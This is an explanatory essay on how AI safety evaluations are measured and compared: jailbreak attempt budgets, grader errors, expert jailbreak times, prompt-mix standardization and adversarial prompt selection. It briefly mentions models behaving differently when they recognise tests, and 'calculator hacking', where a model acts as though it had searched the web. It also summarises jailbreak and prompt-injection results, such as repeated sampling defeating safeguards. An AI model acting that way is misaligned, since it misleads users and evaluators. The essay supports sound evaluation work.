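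A method with 392 tries can score very well even if each try rarely works. The two rates therefore estimate different quantities, like the two-year and three-year survival rates in the medical example. The new method may still be better, but the comparison can't show this because nobody knows what the established method would have scored with 392 tries.

The same mismatch can make jailbreaks look more powerful than they are. In the large comparison by Chu and colleagues, each jailbreak got about 50 tries per prompt, while the plain prompts got only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached a failure rate of 88% and most stayed below 60%, compared with 31% for the plain prompts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model each plain prompt 50 times, at a very high temperature, they got at least one failure on 83% of the prompts. The figures are only roughly comparable,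 because the 83% comes from a different grader and some of the prompts weren't harmful to begin with. But they suggest that repeating a plain prompt can work about as well as some elaborate jailbreaks.

Few people run a model at such a high temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, therefore used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one try each, none succeeded according to any of three graders. With 100 tries each, the success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model that rated how specific and convincing the responses were. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%.

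The graders disagree so widely partly because making many attempts magnifies their mistakes. With 100 responses to each prompt, a single false alarm is enough to count the prompt as a failure. If a grader wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable responses, and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail 63% of the prompts after 100 tries. A grader can therefore be accurate enough for a one-attempt test but useless for a test with 100 attempts. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

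### Different ways of counting the tries

So far, a prompt has counted as failed if the model fails on any try. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful only if all k tries succeed. If a model fails a prompt 90% of the time, ten tries are practically certain to include a failure, but all ten fail only 35% of the time. Under this rule, more tries make the model look safer. The rule is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, but poorly suited to estimating the risk from an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

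Other rates are averages over single tries, so they don't rise with the number of tries allowed. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the average per-query success rate of the defence against indirect prompt injection rises from 96.23% to 99.79%, so Astra's failure rate is 0.21% per query. If tries were independent, the rate for 100 tries could be anything from 0.21% to about 19%.

An "attempt" can mean one message, one long conversation or one complete automated search. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on an open model called Vicuna. The first scored 32% with one response per request, and the second scored 64% with up to 25 responses, spread over five separate searches. When both could use at most five responses, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. That limit also cut the second attack from five searches to one, so the number of tries doesn't fully explain the reversal.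 With only 50 requests and no repeat runs, the exact gaps are also unreliable. The second attack still needed extra calls to the model to rewrite its prompts, so equal numbers of responses did not mean equal effort.

### Curves over attempt budgets

No single number of attempts suits every reader. A teenager who asks a chatbot for something dangerous may give up after one refusal, but an attacker with a script will keep trying. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sent thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request. The system eventually gave a full answer.

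A developer can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the rate for every number of attempts up to some maximum. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra in a test where automated attackers adapt over several turns, plotting what it calls the worst-case defender success rate. The model succeeds at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe assistance in any of them. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in production, so the curve describes the model alone.

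The share of cases in which a model resists every attempt can't rise as the number of attempts grows, and the way it falls shows how the failures are spread across cases. If the share drops quickly and then levels off, the model fails easily on some cases and resists reliably on the rest. If it keeps falling, the model has a small chance of failing on many cases, and more attempts will expose more of them.

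Drawing the whole curve takes no more testing than measuring its last point, because the tester only has to record which attempt failed first. A tester who keeps going after the first failure can get a steadier estimate. Suppose 5 of 100 responses to a prompt are failures. A random selection of 15 of the 100 would include at least one failure 56.4% of the time, so 56.4% is the estimate for 15 attempts at that prompt. Averaging these estimates over all the prompts gives the curve's value at 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues note that this method can't estimate the rate for more attempts than the number of responses collected.

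Testers have to predict the failure rate for more attempts than they ran, and extrapolating from each prompt's observed failure rate usually gives too low an estimate. For example, a model with a 0.5% chance of failing a prompt on each try will get through 100 tries without a failure about 61% of the time. The tester would then record its chance of failure as zero, although 1,000 tries would almost certainly produce a failure.

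Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per prompt to predict the failure rate at 1,000 tries, for 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. Applying the formula to each prompt's observed rate gave predictions that were wrong by 12.04 percentage points on average. Their own method, which first estimates how the chance of failure varies across prompts using a flexible family of curves called beta distributions, was wrong by 1.66 points on average. In one case, the true rate was 92.6%, while the formula gave 77.2% and their method gave 89.4%.

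In their model, the share of prompts on which the target still holds shrinks by a power of the budget:

share holding at N tries = share holding at n tries × (n / N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many prompts have a near-zero chance of failure. If α is 0.4 and 30% of prompts have produced no failure after 100 attempts, about 12% should still have produced none after 1,000.

The prediction's accuracy depends on the assumed distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case in which a similar fit was inaccurate. The model failed some prompts on nearly every try, failed others rarely, and passed a large share on all 100 tries. The fitted curve did not match even the rate the researchers had already measured, so they drew no conclusions beyond 100 tries. A developer making a claim about 1,000 tries has better evidence if it runs them, at least on a sample of prompts.

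A result of zero should also be reported with the number of attempts. Gray Swan's zero on cybersecurity tasks against Claude Opus 5 came from 150 attempts at each task. That is much stronger evidence than zero successes in one attempt, but if each independent attempt at a task had a 0.5% chance of success, 150 attempts would still produce no successes 47% of the time.

Some researchers prefer to combine the success rate and the number of attempts into one score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives full credit to an attack that works on the first query and less credit for each additional step, because the ordinary rate treats a first-query success and a last-query success alike. But an attack that rarely works, but works immediately, can then get the same score as one that works often but slowly. The size of the discount also depends on a judgment about how much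 attackers mind waiting, which readers may not share. A curve of success rate against the number of attempts lets readers choose the query budget that concerns them.

Curves don't remove the problem of private prompt sets, because the company with easier prompts would still look safer at equal budgets.

### Measuring the effort to break a model

Testers can measure how much work it takes to get past a system's safeguards instead of using a fixed set of prompts. AISI times its experts while they look for a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests. To count as strong, the jailbreak must extract forbidden information that is roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide.

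AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI describes this as about 40 times as much effort. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, so a count of the systems it could break would have shown no progress.

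AISI had listed no second edition of the report by late October 2026, but newer figures exist for individual models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the version customers received. For GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

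These times have advantages over a failure rate. Experts adapt to each system, so a developer can't look better by choosing easy prompts. Experts can still break a system in a day even if it passes every prompt on a list, so the measure saturates more slowly. Hours of expert labour also help people judge whether an attacker would bother.

However, they depend heavily on who does the testing. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. The experts also get better with practice and new tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A system that withstood seven hours of work after that announcement may well be stronger than one that withstood seven hours before it.

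The kind of request matters about as much as the system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, said safeguards held for five hours against biological misuse and 10 minutes against requests for other harmful content. GPT-5.5, which lasted six hours on cybersecurity, therefore shouldn't be ranked just below the system that lasted seven hours on biology. Access also matters, because attackers who can download a model can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring around it. Davies estimated that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

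Comparisons are more informative when one team applies the same rules to several developers' systems. Davies said the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and those from others took about five hours. AISI's report gives jailbreak times without naming the systems, so a customer can't use the times to choose a provider.

Luck also affects search times more than their apparent precision suggests. A rough model assumes that a team has the same chance of success in every minute of its search. Under that model, if two systems were equally strong, one search would take at least ten times as long as the other about 18% of the time. It would take at least 42 times as long, the ratio of seven hours to 10 minutes, about 5% of the time. Expert work is probably less random than the model assumes, and the need for a new jailbreak is separate evidence that AISI's later system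 was harder to break. But a tenfold difference between two single searches is weak evidence, and testers would need to repeat the search with different people to get stronger evidence.

The stopping rule affects the result. If a team gives up after ten hours, the right entry for that search is "more than ten hours", and leaving it out makes the system look weaker than it is. The definition of success can matter even more. AISI found that systems answered some malicious requests directly, even in categories they otherwise defended. Finding a universal jailbreak can therefore take hours even when the same system answers a well-chosen malicious question on the first attempt.

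## Differences in the mix of easy and hard prompts

Some harmful requests cause many models to fail, while others cause almost none to fail. A failure rate is an average over the mix of the two in a developer's test, so changing the mix can change the rate a lot even if the model stays the same. Readers can correct for much of this with simple arithmetic if the developer also publishes a rate for each kind of prompt. But they first need to know what counts as "hard", and a developer's own labels can be unreliable.

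### What makes a prompt hard

A prompt's difficulty is how likely models in a stated group are to fail it. A tester measures it by running the prompt several times on each model in the group and averaging the models' failure rates. If ten models fail a prompt in 30% of runs on average, its difficulty for those ten models is 30%. The same prompt's difficulty might be 5% or 60% for ten other models.

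A prompt's difficulty can differ from its severity, the amount of harm a bad answer could do. In its system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model failed on 0.13% of single-turn harmful requests about child safety but on more than 25% of those about illegal and controlled substances, which few people would consider more serious.

A prompt's difficulty is also separate from how often users send it. A request for a cruel joke about a colleague is probably much more common than a question about nerve agents, but that doesn't show which one models fail on more often. Test writers may label a prompt hard because it took ingenuity to write, but only the results can show whether models often fail on it.

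### Anthropic's "higher-difficulty" test

Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard set and 99.14% of those in a set Anthropic calls "higher-difficulty", so it did better on the set meant to be harder. The table shows these results as failure rates, along with those of two earlier models that Anthropic tested on the same sets.

| Model | Standard set, seven languages | Standard set, English only | "Higher-difficulty" set, English only |
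|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 2.36% | 0.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.47% | 2.00% | 0.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 1.63% | 0.81% |

The harder set contains only English prompts, so the English column is the fairer comparison. In that column, all three models failed at least twice as often on the standard set as on the harder one.

Calling the set harder made more sense when Anthropic introduced it in the Opus 4.6 card. People had written the 6,000 prompts in the standard test. For the new test, Anthropic automatically generated 5,000 harmful requests in each of 14 policy areas and experimented with rewording them to make the harmful intent less explicit. In English, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 1.00% of the standard set and 1.38% of the harder one, and Opus 4.5 failed on 0.52% and 0.72%. Opus 4.6 already failed more often on the standard set, at 0.89% compared with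 0.82% on the harder one. Anthropic called the differences marginal.

Before testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the standard set by adding the requests about illegal substances and reorganising the prompts on child safety and eating disorders. In the harder set, it changed only the number of prompts used per area, from 5,000 to 1,000. Between the two cards, Opus 4.6's English failure rate on the standard set rose from 0.89% to 1.63%, while its rate on the harder set stayed at about 0.8%. The model was the same, so the standard set or its grading must have become tougher.

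Anthropic attributes almost all of the 1.43-percentage-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the standard set to the substances prompts. If that is right, those prompts contributed at least about 1.4 of Mythos Preview's 2.16 points. Without them, its failure rate on the standard set would have been at most about 0.8%, nearly the same as its 0.86% on the harder set. This calculation covers all seven languages because Anthropic gives no English figure for the substances prompts. The reversal therefore seems to come mainly from the topics in each set, and the rewording seems to have made little difference.

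Rewording harmless prompts changed refusal rates a lot, but in opposite directions for different models. Anthropic added elaborate justifications and academic framing to harmless questions and counted how often each model refused them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of the standard prompts and 8.50% of the reworded ones, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% of the standard prompts and 0.04% of the reworded ones. Of the four models compared, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest refusal rate on the standard set and the highest on the harder one. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to read a long justification as a sign of bad faith, while Opus 4.6 focused on the question itself. Part of Opus 4.6's improvement came from the lack of non-English prompts in the harder set, but its refusal rate on the standard English prompts alone was still 0.37%.

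The reworded prompts would seem very hard to a tester who measured difficulty with Sonnet 4.5 alone and very easy to one who used only Opus 4.6. The reference group for a comparison between companies should therefore include models from several developers.

### How the mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose developers A and B each test their own model on easy and hard prompts, and that they agree on which prompts are which.

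| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy prompts | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate on hard prompts | 20% | 30% |
| Share of hard prompts in the test | 80% | 10% |
| Published failure rate | 16.2% | 4.8% |

Suppose developer A's model fails on 1% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, while developer B's fails on 2% and 30%. If 80% of A's test prompts are hard but only 10% of B's are, A's published failure rate is 16.2% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20%) and B's is 4.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%). A's published rate is more than three times B's, even though A's model is safer on both kinds of prompt.

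This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens here because A's test consists almost entirely of hard prompts, while B's consists mostly of easy ones. Larger tests with the same proportions would not prevent the reversal. A less extreme mix than the one in the table can also cause it. If B's test stayed the same, A would look worse whenever hard prompts made up more than 20% of A's test.

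### Standardization

Standardization means recomputing the rates as if every model had faced the same mix of prompts. It takes four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into groups, called strata, using one rule for every developer's test. The rule might use difficulty, topic, language or a combination of them.
2. Measure each model's failure rate within each stratum.
3. Choose the weights, which are the share of each stratum in the common mix.
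4. Multiply each model's rates by the weights and add up the results.

With equal weights for easy and hard prompts, A's failure rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%, and B's is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. A now correctly has the lower rate, and would with any other weights applied to both developers, because its model fails less often on both easy and hard prompts.

The weights given to easy and hard prompts matter more when one model does better on the easy ones and the other on the hard ones. If model C fails 1% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones, and model D fails 3% and 20%, then C has the lower overall rate only when fewer than one prompt in six is hard. No statistical method can determine which mix is right. A company that runs a homework helper might reasonably choose C, and a bank that expects determined attackers might choose D. If developers published separate rates for easy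 and hard prompts, both customers could apply their own weights.

Reweighting also reduces precision. If B ran 1,000 prompts, only 100 of them were hard, so its 30% failure rate on hard prompts has a margin of error of about 9 points. Hard prompts count for only a tenth of B's published rate, so that rate's margin is little more than one point. In the standardized rate they count for half, and the margin grows to about 4.5 points.

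### What hospitals do

Health services have the same problem when they compare hospitals' death rates. A specialist centre that accepts the sickest patients may have a higher death rate than a small hospital that sends such patients elsewhere, even if the centre treats every kind of patient better. Analysts therefore adjust the rates for case mix, using facts such as each patient's age, diagnosis and other illnesses.

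A common version divides a hospital's actual deaths by the number expected if its patients had died at the average rate for patients like them. A ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected. The same calculation works for models. If an average model fails 1.5% of easy prompts and 25% of hard ones, it would fail 20.3% of A's test and 3.85% of B's. A's actual failure rate of 16.2% then gives a ratio of 0.80, and B's rate of 4.8% gives a ratio of 1.25.

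This method is convenient because a developer only has to publish its overall failure rate and its mix of prompts, although somebody still has to measure the average model's failure rate in each stratum. But each ratio depends on the developer's own mix, so two ratios are not strictly comparable. If A and B had identical models that failed 3% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, A's would fail 16.6% of its test and get a ratio of 0.82, while B's would fail 4.7% and get 1.22. A's model would therefore look safer than average and B's more dangerous. Applying the same weights to both models' easy and hard failure rates avoids this, and with an even mix both would get 11.5%.

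Case-mix adjustment is also limited to what hospitals record, a well-known weakness that common weights share. Patients with the same recorded diagnosis may differ greatly in how ill they are. A hospital that records its patients' other illnesses more thoroughly will have more expected deaths, so it will look better even if its care hasn't changed. A developer would benefit in the same way from labeling more prompts "hard". Moving the most difficult of the easy prompts into the hard stratum lowers the failure rate there, and can also lower the rate among the remaining easy prompts.

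### Weights from real use

For many readers, it makes sense to weight easy and hard prompts by how often users send them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, argues for this approach to hateful content, saying it matters little that a determined user can extract some hateful statements so long as such statements are rare in practice.

OpenAI's method of weighting towards real use does not require strata. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) gives a fuller account of the traffic estimates in OpenAI's system cards. The researchers remove information that identifies users, pick user messages at random from recent conversations, discard everything that followed them and have the new model write the next reply. Once the model is released, they grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

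Because the conversations are chosen at random, each kind of message appears in the sample about as often as in real use, without reweighting. The model is also less likely to recognise these conversations as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both the real and the resampled conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

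The study also shows why nobody can simply rescale the results of a hard test. It compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's challenging prompts with the rates the researchers later observed in real conversations.

| Category | Challenging prompts | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | About 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | About 330 |
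| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | About 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | About 60 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

The ratio of the failure rate on challenging prompts to the failure rate in real use varies twentyfold between violence and sexual content. Nonviolent wrongdoing has no usable ratio, because GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt but still failed in real use. The ratio also varies between models. For harassment, it was about 750 for GPT-5, more than twice the figure for GPT-5.4. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the challenging prompts but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in real use.

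OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses a single conversion factor in a test of how often answers show harmful stereotypes that depend on whether the user has a typically male or female name. OpenAI chose the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10. But it picked them because they often produced biased answers from GPT-4o mini, a much older model. They may not be ten times as difficult for GPT-5.4, so the right factor could be quite different.

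Williams and colleagues tried a more careful conversion. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of three earlier models, relating the logarithm of the failure rate on challenging prompts to the logarithm of the rate in real use. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate in real use. The prediction for violence was close, at 12.1 per 100,000 against an observed 13.7, but the prediction for nonviolent wrongdoing was far too low, at 0.7 against 11.4. Resampling real conversations gave a better forecast in six of the nine categories. That is a modest advantage, and three data points per category are very few for fitting a line.

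### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories before looking at about 700,000 real conversations. They had improved the method after the model's release, but before anyone on the team saw the results. They also made forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

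Resampling was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases over three releases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Resampling predicted the direction in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7.

However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming it would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Resampling was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, resampling was closer in eight. A developer can therefore use it to spot a large deterioration before release, but it gives little help with small differences between models, and the differences between leading companies' models may well be small.

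The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do sums but behaves as though it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as the way tools respond. Changes in what users asked mattered less. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

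The harassment forecasts were all too low. The method predicted 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 failures per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the observed rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. OpenAI had expected its estimates to be too high. Because the error was nearly the same size each time, it has little effect when OpenAI compares its own models, but it would matter in a comparison with another company whose method did not have this bias. If it also affected the harassment estimate for GPT-5.5, the real rate would be about 0.1% instead of 0.056%.

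Other errors could affect two models differently. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that removing personal information from conversations may have caused its grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none, and that this may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking to different degrees. The method also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have responded to the new model or how the conversation would have continued.

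Real use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompt and other settings during those weeks, so not all of the variation came from users. Still, two companies could get different rates just because they measured their traffic in different months.

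A test weighted by real use will also usually miss rare dangers. If a model makes a catastrophic mistake once in every 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Mowshowitz's argument about hateful statements does not apply to instructions for a weapon, where a single answer could be enough to cause serious harm. For such harms, a test full of hard prompts is more informative than a sample of ordinary traffic.

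### When reweighting fails

Standardization requires a failure rate for every stratum in the common mix. If B had tested no hard prompts, its rate on them could be anything from 0% to 100%, and its standardized rate with equal weights could be anything from 1% to 51%. A's 10.5% falls inside that range, so the results would not show whether A or B had the lower rate. Anthropic's harder set has such a gap. It contains no prompts about illegal substances, the area in which Mythos Preview did worst, so reweighting its results could not reveal that weakness.

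Prompts in the same stratum must also be similarly difficult at each company. OpenAI builds its challenging prompts around poor responses from its own models, while Anthropic labels prompts "higher-difficulty" based on how it wrote them. If half of all models fail on A's hard prompts and a fifth fail on B's, then A's 20% and B's 30% are rates for different tasks, and giving both a weight of one half does not make them comparable. Strata based on topic have a similar problem, because two sets of requests about drugs can differ greatly in difficulty. Testing prompts on a group of models from several companies could show which prompts are hard, and statistical models can estimate the difficulty of each prompt separately, but both methods require running the same prompts on more than one company's models.

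Failure rates estimated from real traffic are hard to compare because companies have different users. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of harmful requests and never fail on other requests. If one message in 1,000 is harmful at the first company and one in 10,000 at the second, their overall failure rates are 0.01% and 0.001%, although the models are equally safe. Readers could correct for this if each company published the share of harmful requests in its traffic and the failure rate on those requests, but they can't do it with only the overall rate.

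Even within one company, a result for one group of users may not hold for another. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI regards this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since its customers use the models differently. The main study left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programmers on the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

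Running every company's model on the same real conversations would make the tests equally difficult, but companies usually can't share these conversations because they are private. Sheahan and Carroll therefore tried a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT's models.

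The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then used the failure rates to predict those in OpenAI's real traffic. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but far too rough to tell two similar models apart. When the researchers ranked the five models within each category, the WildChat ranking and the real one had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The predictions were much worse for failures involving tools and longer tasks.

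They then ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations and had GPT-5.4 Thinking look for any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had also appeared in an earlier comparison using Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order with o3 as the grader, but o3 is also from OpenAI.

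Testing every model on the same conversations gives them all the same mix of easy and hard prompts, but that mix may not match what any developer's current users send. In about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations, the user wrote at most two messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A model that is unusually safe in short chats but fails unusually often in long tasks with tools would get a misleadingly low failure rate.

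## How choosing hard cases distorts rankings

Test sets differ in how their hard prompts got there, as well as in how many they contain. A tester can write prompts that ought to be difficult, or run a large pool of prompts on a model and keep the ones it failed. Keeping prompts because particular models failed them is called adversarial selection. It makes a test harder for most models, but usually hardest for the model whose failures supplied the prompts. Testers choose hard prompts in roughly three ways:

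- **General difficulty:** they keep prompts that many models fail, judged by a broad group that doesn't include the models they want to compare.
- **One developer's failures:** they keep prompts that one company's own models failed.
- **A panel's failures:** they keep prompts that at least one of several companies' models failed.

All three ways of choosing hard cases raise the published failure rates. Only choosing from one developer's failures builds in a bias against that developer, although using a badly composed panel can have nearly the same effect.

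### How the safer model comes out worse

Suppose models A and B, from different companies, answer the same 10,000 harmful prompts. A fails 500 of them and B fails 800, including 200 that A also fails. A is the safer model, with a failure rate of 5% against B's 8%. A's developer then uses the 500 prompts that A failed as its new, harder test. A fails all 500, and B fails only the 200 that both models failed before.

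| Prompts in the test | Number of prompts | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full pool | 10,000 | 5% | 8% |
| Those A failed | 500 | 100% | 40% |
| Those B failed | 800 | 25% | 100% |
| Those either model failed | 1,100 | 45.5% | 72.7% |

On the test built from A's failures, A looks two and a half times as dangerous as B. If each model always repeats its failures, A fails 100% of the cases on this test, so no other model can have a higher failure rate, even one that failed half of the full pool.

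The panel rule, in the last row, ranks the models correctly. It also preserves the ratio between their failure rates (72.7% is 1.6 times 45.5%, just as 8% is 1.6 times 5%), because it removes only the 8,900 prompts that neither model failed.

A panel still favours models that were not part of it. Suppose a third model, C, fails 900 of the 10,000 prompts, 400 of which are among the panel's 1,100. C then fails 36.4% of the panel's test and looks safer than A and B, although it is the worst of the three. The test leaves out C's other 500 failures because the panel passed those prompts. A newly released model always has this advantage on a test built from older models' failures.

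Quotas can bring back the original reversal. Suppose the panel consists of B and two nearly identical models from A's developer, which fail the same 500 prompts. The tester takes 300 failures from each of the three. A fails all 600 prompts that came from its developer's two models and about 75 of the 300 that came from B, for a rate of 75%. B fails its own 300 and about 240 of the other 600, for a rate of 60%. A, the safer model, looks worse because its developer's models supplied twice as many prompts as B did, even though each model supplied the same number.

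### Why failures shrink on a second run

So far we have assumed that each model fails the same prompts every time. In practice, a model may fail a prompt on one try and pass it on the next, so a collection of failures includes some prompts that the model failed by chance.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each of 500 prompts and a 2% chance of failing each of another 500. If a tester runs it once on every prompt, it should fail about 100 from the first group and 10 from the second, or 11% of the full set. The tester then keeps only those 110 prompts and runs the same model on them again. This time it should fail about 20 (100 × 20% + 10 × 2% = 20.2), or about 18% of them.

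The model failed 100% of these prompts when the tester selected them and 18% afterwards, though it had not changed. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme result tends to be less extreme the next time. The rate stays above 11% because the selection favored harder prompts, with 100 of the 110 coming from the more difficult half.

This can easily be mistaken for progress. A developer might run version 2 on the prompts that version 1 failed and announce that it now handles 82% of them, even though version 1 would also have handled 82% if run again. Even a worse model could appear to be an improvement. If version 2 failed the two halves 30% and 3% of the time, it would fail 16.5% of the full set, which is 1.5 times version 1's rate. On the 110 selected prompts it would fail 27.5%, so its developer could still say that it had fixed more than 70% of the old failures.

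How far the rate falls depends on how consistently the model fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests models on mathematical word problems with varying details and finds that failures concentrate on a small set of inputs that a model repeatedly gets wrong. Such failures would mostly recur in a second run.

Prompt injections seem to be less consistent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from several companies. The researchers then ran each of 2,679 successful attacks once on every model. Many failed even against the model they had originally beaten, though at least half of those that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again. A developer that had fixed nothing might therefore find that a sizeable share of the known attacks on its model had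 stopped working.

The simplest protection is to run the old and new versions on the same test and compare the results. OpenAI did this for an update to ChatGPT's default model, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports. It built two new test sets around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, then ran the August and October versions on both. The failure rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4% on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 49.3% to 2.4% on conversations about unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

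Failures fell by 90% on one set and 95% on the other between the August and October versions. Luck at selection probably explains little of these drops, because OpenAI ran the August version again. The sets may still be biased against the August version, since they concentrate on weaknesses that existing models had and contain few that only the October version might have. In its summary, OpenAI says the update cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. A smaller reduction is what one would expect if the sets were biased, but the summary uses a different criterion, so the gap doesn't measure the bias.

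### OpenAI's tests and its older models

OpenAI used the same kind of selection for the challenging prompts in its system cards, called Production Benchmarks, which it built around cases where its existing models responded poorly. Even comparisons within one of its tables therefore need some caution. If many of the harassment prompts were chosen because GPT-5.1 or its close relatives had failed them, any new model with different weaknesses would have shown some of the fall in harassment failures between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. The selection distorts comparisons with other companies even more, since Claude models might do better on these prompts than GPT models of equal overall safety simply because the prompts weren't selected for Claude's failures.

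The most extreme figures are in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026. OpenAI's static jailbreak evaluation is a fixed set of prompts that other AI models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The table shows these figures as failure rates.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
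|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% | 41.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI says the older models' low refusal rates are "expected", because the prompts were designed to jailbreak them, and that the results do not represent real traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.7% of the time on OpenAI's separate test of severe biology requests, but a reader who missed OpenAI's note might conclude that it gives dangerous biology help almost every time. The order of the two older models is also doubtful. Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on high-risk biology by more than the margins of error, but that could be because the attackers spent more of their effort on Sol.

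Astra's lead could also come from its training, because OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers. If the same attackers wrote the test, Astra may have learned to resist their particular methods. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, which it had not used to generate training data. It reports only a combined failure rate for the two halves, but that rate limits how different they can be. Even if all of Astra's failures on high-risk biology were in the held-out half, it would have failed only 5.4% of that half. Sol must have failed at least 88.4% of the same prompts, so familiarity with the attackers can't explain the gap in biology. In cybersecurity the limits are too wide to rule that explanation out, since Astra's rate on the held-out half could be as high as 17% and Sol's could be anywhere from 0% to 82%.

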